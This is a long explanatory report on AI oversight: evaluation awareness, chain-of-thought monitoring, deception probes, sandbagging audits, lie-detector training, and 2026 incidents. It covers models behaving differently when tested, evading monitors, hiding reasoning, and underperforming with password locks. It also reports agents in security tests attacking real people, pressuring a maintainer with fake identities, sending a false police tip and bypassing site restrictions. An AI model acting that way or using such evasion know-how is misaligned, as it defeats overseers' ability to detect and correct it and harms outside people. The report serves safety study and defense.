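Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that he first saw it arise without prompting in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. When OpenAI later reviewed o3's training, it found that the share of scheming tests in which the model wrote about being in such a test had risen from 2% to 20.6%.

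This rise happened before o3 had any safety training, during a phase that aimed only to make it more capable and included no scheming tests. OpenAI suspects that thinking about how somebody will score a task helps a model get high scores. If so, developers may keep producing evaluation awareness without trying to.

Recent figures are much higher. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own figure is 43%, up from 32% for its earlier model Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The two figures measure different things. AISI's 96% includes runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test and then dismissed the idea. Anthropic counted only transcripts in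 which readings of the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a choice the model made.

A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do to a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of the situations it takes to be real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, then:

measured rate of misbehaviour = *r*(1 − *a*)

If *r* is 10% and *a* is 90%, the tests would show a rate of 1%. The rate in real use would be ten times higher, as long as the model never mistook real use for a test.

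That is close to the worst case. A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, just as a shop assistant may suspect that a customer is a mystery shopper and serve him no differently. Evaluation awareness also doesn't always make models look better. OpenAI compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training with the version it released. In the quiz, reasoning about scoring or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

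OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a test that pushed o3 to falsify records. In the later model, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. That model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its suspicions. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which.

So developers need to measure the effect of evaluation awareness as well as its frequency. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly does this for Mythos 5.2, and says little about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. There is evidence of an effect in models other than o3. According to a summary by Bharadwaj, researchers at AISI and the AI company Goodfire found that newer models with publicly available weights mention tests more often, and that this makes them appear safer than they are.

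A model also has to distinguish tests from real use before it can exploit the difference. A model that always suspected a test would have to behave well all the time, much like a CIA officer who expects a random polygraph. But OpenAI's models rarely reason about scoring or oversight in real use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of conversations with the company's internal coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures can't be compared directly with the 96% for Mythos 5.2, which is a different model. Ordinary requests also seldom offer any reward for deception, which may explain much of the gap.

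Developers can respond by making their tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the real settings in which models work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Tests made from ordinary work should be harder for a model to recognise. But ordinary work contains few opportunities to scheme, so testers need a great many tasks to find a rare problem.

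OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity (whether a test result holds outside the test). OpenAI no longer treats fixed tests as enough. It also monitors models during training and use, simulates deployment, and runs audits in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour.

Evaluation awareness weakens evidence from good behaviour more than evidence from bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers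 to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

### Why reading the reasoning can work

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for monitoring a model's chain of thought. It is a position paper by about 40 researchers from the leading AI companies, AISI and elsewhere. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it.

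Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be revealing. The stronger one is that models need to write to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes information up through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text it writes. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through that text. A calculation with more steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the written reasoning, much as most people need paper for long division. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious harms to require this much planning, though they leave the question open.

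The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they don't need to. Some that were about to cheat have written "Let's hack". Developers usually reward a reasoning model only for its final answer, so it has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look harmless. Reading that reasoning can reveal misbehaviour that a monitor would otherwise miss, but finding nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

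False alarms can also do much less harm here than in a search for spies. If a monitor flags a harmless action, the developer can often have the model generate another with little trouble, and nobody's career suffers. Korbak and colleagues therefore think even a monitor with a high false alarm rate could be useful.

*Monitoring Monitorability* tested monitors on a broad set of evaluations and found that they did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. Leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. These results support the claim that written reasoning carries useful information, but they don't show that it contains everything that matters.

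### Why the reasoning may become less useful

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently build their models. If developers greatly expand training that rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift from readable English. If they train the reasoning itself, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, it may reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. Training the answers to please people can indirectly have a similar effect, because the same network produces both. New architectures could let a model reason at length without writing anything down.

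Even a monitor that works well may gradually make models' written reasoning less useful as evidence. If developers use it to find and fix problems in each round of training, they may unintentionally favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if later training has made its reasoning less revealing.

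There are now signs of the decline they worried about. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model that can do more without written working needs to write down less of its reasoning.

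AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to. They still have trouble doing this consistently when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests relied on explicit instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Models may also write their reasoning differently if they think somebody is reading it. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

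OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. It also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors, though this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them. OpenAI has seen no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules.

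A new model can misbehave less than its predecessor and still have as many bad actions go undetected, if the monitor misses a larger share of them. For example, ten bad actions go undetected whether the monitor misses 10% of 100 or 20% of 50. The lower number of flags in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks is encouraging, but a model may also receive fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to see.

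Some co-authors of the 2025 position paper now disagree in public about Astra, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed reports that it deliberately accepted less visibility into the model in return for better performance. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist and one of the paper's authors, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

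### How long oversight may keep working

In May 2026 AISI published a broader assessment based on a literature review, its own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, examined five sources of information about what a model is doing:

- its behaviour
- its chain of thought
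- its internal activations and circuits, which researchers can examine with tools such as probes
- its memory architecture, meaning how it stores information as it works
- training that encourages it to be honest about itself.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises research which found that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's models, and that developers could still gain by using them more. But the researchers concluded that these methods depend on features of today's models that are likely to erode unless developers act. They identified more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse, and newer methods are not mature enough to make up for the loss. Developers don't routinely track many of the features that oversight depends on, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

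The experts disagreed about how useful the current evidence is, including whether tests that tempt a model to misbehave provide any meaningful evidence about its safety in use. They also disagreed about whether models trained to be honest would stay honest outside training, and whether models that reason internally would replace those that reason in text. They were divided, too, on whether developers could prevent harm by watching and restricting a model's actions, even without good evidence that the model itself is trustworthy.

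By December AISI had begun to measure the decline. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. In simulations, a monitor that saw only actions missed a larger share of recent models' attempts to exceed their limits than of earlier models' attempts. But it caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions, and Mythos 5.2, tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, refused to make an attempt in most of its runs.

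AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Jordan Taylor, lead author on both reports, gave a similar personal view after the May report, writing that overseers can currently catch most models that deliberately do bad things, but may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

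AISI can estimate how reliably its monitor detects some simpler kinds of misconduct, such as cheating in tests of models' abilities. It checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, but still treats its counts as minimum figures because the monitor may miss cases. Researchers can't run this check for scheming because they still lack confirmed examples.

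## Looking for deception inside the model

Developers can also record a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. These may differ between honest and deceptive answers even when the text of both looks honest. The polygraph was based on a similar hope that lying would produce distinctive signals in the body, but none of the signals it measures is specific to lying.

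### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns activations into a score for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a recipe that they took from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

1. The researchers take about 200 simple statements and feed each one to the model twice, as if it were the model's own answer. One copy comes with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
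2. They record the activations at one layer of the network for every token except the last five. The recording may therefore stop at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest", so that the probe can't simply learn to recognise true statements.
3. They fit a weight to each activation, so that the weighted sum is high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one. Together the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.
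4. They average over an answer's tokens and choose a threshold that keeps false alarms on harmless answers to an acceptable rate, such as 1%.

With *a* for the activations, *w* for the weights and *c* for a constant:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *c*

estimated probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If a model had only two activations, 1.5 and 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, the score would be 2 and the estimated probability 88%. This is the probability that the model was instructed to pretend to be deceptive, so it is useful only if real deception produces similar activations.

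### Good scores that don't always carry over

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The AUCs were above 0.96. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). These results are impressive given that the probes had learned from statements about whales. But the probes sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

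Natarajan and colleagues tested the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. The AUC was 0.984 when the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 on a part of MASK, an honesty benchmark, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

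The average AUC was 0.689, and the best all-round probe Natarajan and colleagues could find raised it only to 0.721. Probes trained on examples from the same collection they were tested on did far better, with AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The activations evidently contain the information, but a developer needs the right examples to find it, and developers lack such examples for scheming. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for that.

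In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scenarios had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Choosing directions that another AI model judged more general raised the AUC on the second insider trading test to 0.881, but raised the sandbagging AUC only to 0.662.

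A probe can also have a high AUC but catch few deceptive runs at a low false alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning an Amazon purchase, and compared the agents' reports with logs of what they had done. A probe tested on false claims by Gemini had an AUC of 0.979, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

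Those false alarm rates apply to each turn, and a run lasts 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the 1% threshold would flag about 15% of harmless runs, and the 5% threshold more than half. The probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so the method was closer to analyzing Gemini's text than to examining Gemini's internal activity.

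At the other extreme, *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect AUCs on several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These tests used 11 to 40 pairs of answers, far too few to establish a low miss rate. A probe trained on lies about geography also separated truth from lies about science and history without error. But every lie came from the same role-play template and every honest answer from a plain question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma acknowledges. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the method of eliciting lies, the average AUC was 0.821.

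### Which answers are really deceptive?

All these figures depend on correct labels, which are much harder to get for strategic deception than for spam or card fraud. Smith and colleagues argue that this is because the labels depend on what a model believes and wants. They treat a system as having a belief or desire to the extent that assuming so helps predict what it does.

Some deception involves no strategy. A stick insect fools predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to change what the other player believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, is harder to classify. It may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One clue is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

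The same doubt arises with AI models. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues are also unsure about a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities without setting off a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. They guess that it had picked up a habit. A benchmark that mixes reflexes with strategies is hard to interpret, because a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag the wrong answers given to Alice, and the benchmark would count each one as a miss.

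Role-play raises a different doubt, about whether a model's false statement is deception at all. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so researchers often need a fictional scene to get them to lie. In one scene from MASK, a secret service agent guards documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the agent, falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, as a novelist could write the same scene without deceiving anyone.

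When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. This looks like evaluation awareness, although the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the scene was. The AUC of 0.374 on MASK may therefore be partly due to the benchmark. The insider trading test behind some of the best probe results is also artificial, because the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

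A false answer is sometimes closer to a refusal than to deception. When a user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a single-letter answer, Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong one. In some of these cases it then explained that it was trying to disrupt the project, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemini then told users so. Gemini may have been mistaken rather than lying, because they found it very difficult to talk it out of the claim. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it returned to its usual identity once they invited it to stop role-playing. Two nearly identical prompts can thus produce an honest mistake and a performance, and a careless benchmark would count both as deception.

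The underlying difficulty is that we are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes. If we know any two of what someone wants, what they believe and what they do, we can usually work out the third. We can safely guess that an animal wants food and safety, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. In a chat, a model only produces words, so we have no other behavior to check them against. Aldrich Ames's answers never contradicted his story, but his bank records did, and investigators used them to catch him.

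### Five ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think each is valuable and none is enough alone.

Researchers could look for any statement that a model knows to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception. A developer could also ask a suspect model follow-up questions and check whether its answers include statements it knows to be false. But both approaches still require establishing what the model knows, so reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs remain problems.

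Labels could come from the chain of thought instead. If a model writes out a plan to mislead its user, there is little doubt that it is being deceptive, and Smith and colleagues considered this approach sound for the models of 2025. But every example labelled deceptive would then contain a written plan. A detector could score perfectly by recognising the plan, yet miss deception by a model that doesn't write one down, which is when developers would most need to look inside the model.

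Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can plant a belief or a tendency to lie. Training a model to lie may produce only another reflex. Planting a belief sometimes works, but researchers have to check that the model holds it, using the same methods as for any other belief. Checking becomes harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Zhang and colleagues based their labels on such contradictions, though they state that they are judging misleading reports, not intent. Natural cases also have more possible explanations than staged ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings.

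The remaining option is to hope that a detector trained on simple lies will also work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody can test this without trustworthy examples of complex lies, though they don't predict that it will fail. A developer would want such a test before delaying a release because a probe flagged a model that seemed to behave well.

### Audits with a planted secret

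Researchers who plant the deception at least know which model is deceptive. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included examining the model's internals and searching its training data. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the team that could only question the model failed. The exercise included no models without a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

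In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on certain tests unless the input contained a kind of password. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits the team had added to confuse the auditors.

The auditors spent up to 160 hours of staff time on the five models and classified one correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, and they named one of the two real sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. Probes had flagged that sandbagger on many of the tests, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act. Their distrust is understandable, because the probes also reacted to a harmless model's odd habits and didn't work on the other sandbagger. In an easier practice game, the auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers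 and accused no harmless model.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether its scores jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but some harmless models improved too. The auditors ended up classifying two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

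Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct solution restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though some of the tests were run after the game. As a procedural control, a developer could train every model this way before measuring its abilities, without deciding which ones to suspect. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for the short term. The training requires correct solutions, which may not exist for open-ended research. A model that recognised the training might also perform well during it and hold back elsewhere.

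Deception planted for a test can be harder or easier to detect than deception that arises naturally. These sandbagging models learned the behaviour directly in training and didn't need to reason about when to underperform, so there was no written plan for the auditors to find. But the models also had no goals to protect, and training may overcome a password lock more easily than a real motive.

The auditors' failure shows that their methods do not reliably expose every sandbagging model, but a natural schemer might reveal itself in its reasoning. Success on a planted case is good evidence only about natural cases that resemble it, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a trained habit resembles a strategy. Ten models and one team of auditors are also too few to estimate error rates. Two of every five models were sandbaggers, which is probably a much higher rate than developers face.

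### Training with a lie detector

A developer with a good detector may want to use it in training to teach the model not to lie, but the model may instead learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI tested when each outcome occurs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the conversation, so it was clear which answer was deceptive.

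Simulated reviewers then compared the answers. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so a model could always do best by lying undetected. Many of the models became honest anyway. Three things made the difference:

- **The catch rate.** Some models learned by trying out their own answers and seeing how they scored. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one such model ended up lying 8% of the time. With detectors that caught fewer than about 70%, such models lied more than 85% of the time.
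- **The freedom to experiment.** Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates, probably because they had little chance to discover what the detector missed.
- **The pull towards an honest starting point.** A strong penalty for drifting away from the original model brought lying close to zero, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies.

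The detector's threshold therefore affects what the model learns. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector caught about 91% of lies, but at 0.1% it caught only about 68%. A developer who reduced false alarms to save reviewers' time could end up training the model to evade the detector instead of to be honest.

One model that evaded its detector lied 93% of the time. Almost all its answers scored below the detection threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to check for evasion with a separate monitor that is not used in training. They also warn that larger models may need fewer examples to find a detector's gaps.

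### What each side would count as success

FAR.AI's Deception Team thinks internal detection deserves much more attention. The team argues that a model might learn to deny misbehaviour by reflex, but one that lies only when it won't be caught, and keeps its story consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is lying. A monitor that reads only a model's output may need to be about as capable as the model, and then developers have to trust the monitor as well. A probe avoids this problem because it is too simple to collude with the model. The team also expects ordinary training will seldom hide these representations, because the model needs them for other tasks.

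Smith and colleagues doubt that such a shared signal must exist. A chess program may often use a certain kind of attack without representing that attack internally, because it chooses each move through a fresh search. Deception could similarly be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single internal representation. The uneven results on Gemma are consistent with this possibility, while Nyoma's transfer between model families is some evidence against it.

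The two sides largely agree about the present evidence. FAR.AI's team admits that nobody knows how well probes carry over to new situations, and considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model with only a lie detector as protection. In February 2026 FAR.AI invited about 25 researchers to a workshop, where they voted on standards for evaluating deception detectors. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that they agreed almost unanimously that a serious paper must establish ground truth. Another standard was to test how well a detector holds up when developers train against it. Nine of the 16 who voted on that standard wanted to drop it, mainly because they saw it as a separate research question.

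FAR.AI's team would consider internal methods successful if they matched output monitors in typical cases and held up better under adversarial pressure. Developers could then trust what a model says in safety tests, correct the problems they find and test again. Smith and colleagues first want better examples of deception, in which role-play and changed beliefs have been ruled out.

They also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally skilled players play a game that rewards bluffing, and only one has a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must be picking up something useful. Workshop participants also rated games of this kind highly. Researchers would still have to vary the game. In Werewolf, for example, some players are secretly werewolves and have to lie about it, so a detector could do well just by identifying the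 werewolves.

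## Restricting AI agents after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents working on security exercises attacked real people and organisations. Developers and testers had no detector that could have identified these agents beforehand. They responded with more monitoring, but they also restricted every agent, however well it behaved, by cutting it off from the internet, narrowing its permissions and building ways to stop it quickly.

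### How long the incidents went unnoticed

AISI regularly tests how well models can break into simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it ran one such exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

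The agents took these actions between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, after up to three days of misbehaviour, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The team noticed it through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring this kind of test as it ran.

The malicious code failed because it needed the maintainer's approval. This was a procedural control, but it still relied on the maintainer to recognise bad code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

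Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case in them, dating from January.

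Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but it also shows how much material a developer may have to search to find a handful of cases.

In October Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and worked around restrictions, sometimes on websites run by US government agencies. The company considered the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

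In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The model sent this false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include both detection and reporting, so Anthropic may have noticed the tip well before it told the police.

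### What developers and testers restricted

The main restrictions limit harm in different ways:

| Restriction | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| No live internet access in testing or training | An agent that exceeds its task reaching outside people or systems |
| Narrower permissions | One misbehaving agent or hijacked account exposing a whole system |
| A central halt order | An agent continuing while staff work out how to stop it |
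| Review before each wider release | A problem in a research model spreading to staff, then to the public |
| Written safety cases | A developer going ahead without setting out why it thinks the risk is acceptable |

AISI's cyber tests had open internet access as standard in July, but AISI now requires testers to justify it, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, Anthropic made isolation the default for its own cyber tests and asked outside testers of its unreleased models to do the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also tells testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which might have prevented the January incident. After the October report, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal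 Tests*, 2026). OpenAI announced a similar ban for the training of its most advanced models (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

The narrower permissions apply least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, to research systems. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most of this work preceded the July reports, but it did not properly cover evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar cuts in standing privileges. OpenAI also designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or service would not be enough to reach the internet.

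The halt order works through a central system that connects all the research jobs in which OpenAI's models produce output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so a technical failure doesn't leave agents running unsupervised.

But the halt order limits harm only after somebody has detected a problem and decided to intervene. Even if AISI had been able to stop its agents in 35 seconds instead of an hour, the agents would still have had up to three days before anyone noticed.

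OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. This limits how many people and systems an undiscovered problem can affect, but reviewers still have to judge evidence about the model's behaviour.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about the risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers or actions and learns from their scores.) OpenAI treated full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

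Writing down a safety case makes it easier for others to find the weak step in the argument, but it doesn't improve the evidence. A case that relies on good behaviour in tests has the same weakness as those tests, since the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four. Outside assessors can notice when a developer is fooling itself, but they will face the same shortage of confirmed examples of scheming as the developer does.

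### The monitoring that came with the restrictions

Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs. Both can prevent harm, but they still rely on detection, so any action they miss goes ahead.

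OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token it generates. These detectors pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the job to continue, much as NeurIPS put it on authors. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the stop is automatic for models that reach the internet during training.

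Anthropic's experience shows why a rule for handling alarms matters. Its automatic monitors flagged training exercises in which a model could score well by cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed exercises stayed in use too long. To test the effect of such exercises, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model would attack outside systems to complete a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

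Monitoring also has to keep up with the models, and AISI's measurements suggest that many of the properties it depends on are weakening.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

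They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is limited evidence in either direction. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its own conclusions.

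Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its goals, so nobody has to detect its intentions. Procedural controls have the same advantage, but developers try to keep those controls in place, whereas they spend billions trying to remove the limits on what their models can do. If the next model can carry out such a plan, METR's main reason for confidence no longer applies, and the developer has to rely on the safeguards and training that METR trusted less.

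The change may also be hard to predict. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Developers establish what a model can't do largely by testing it, but AISI's auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible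 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

### Costs, exceptions and workarounds

Restrictions slow useful work. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to research. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

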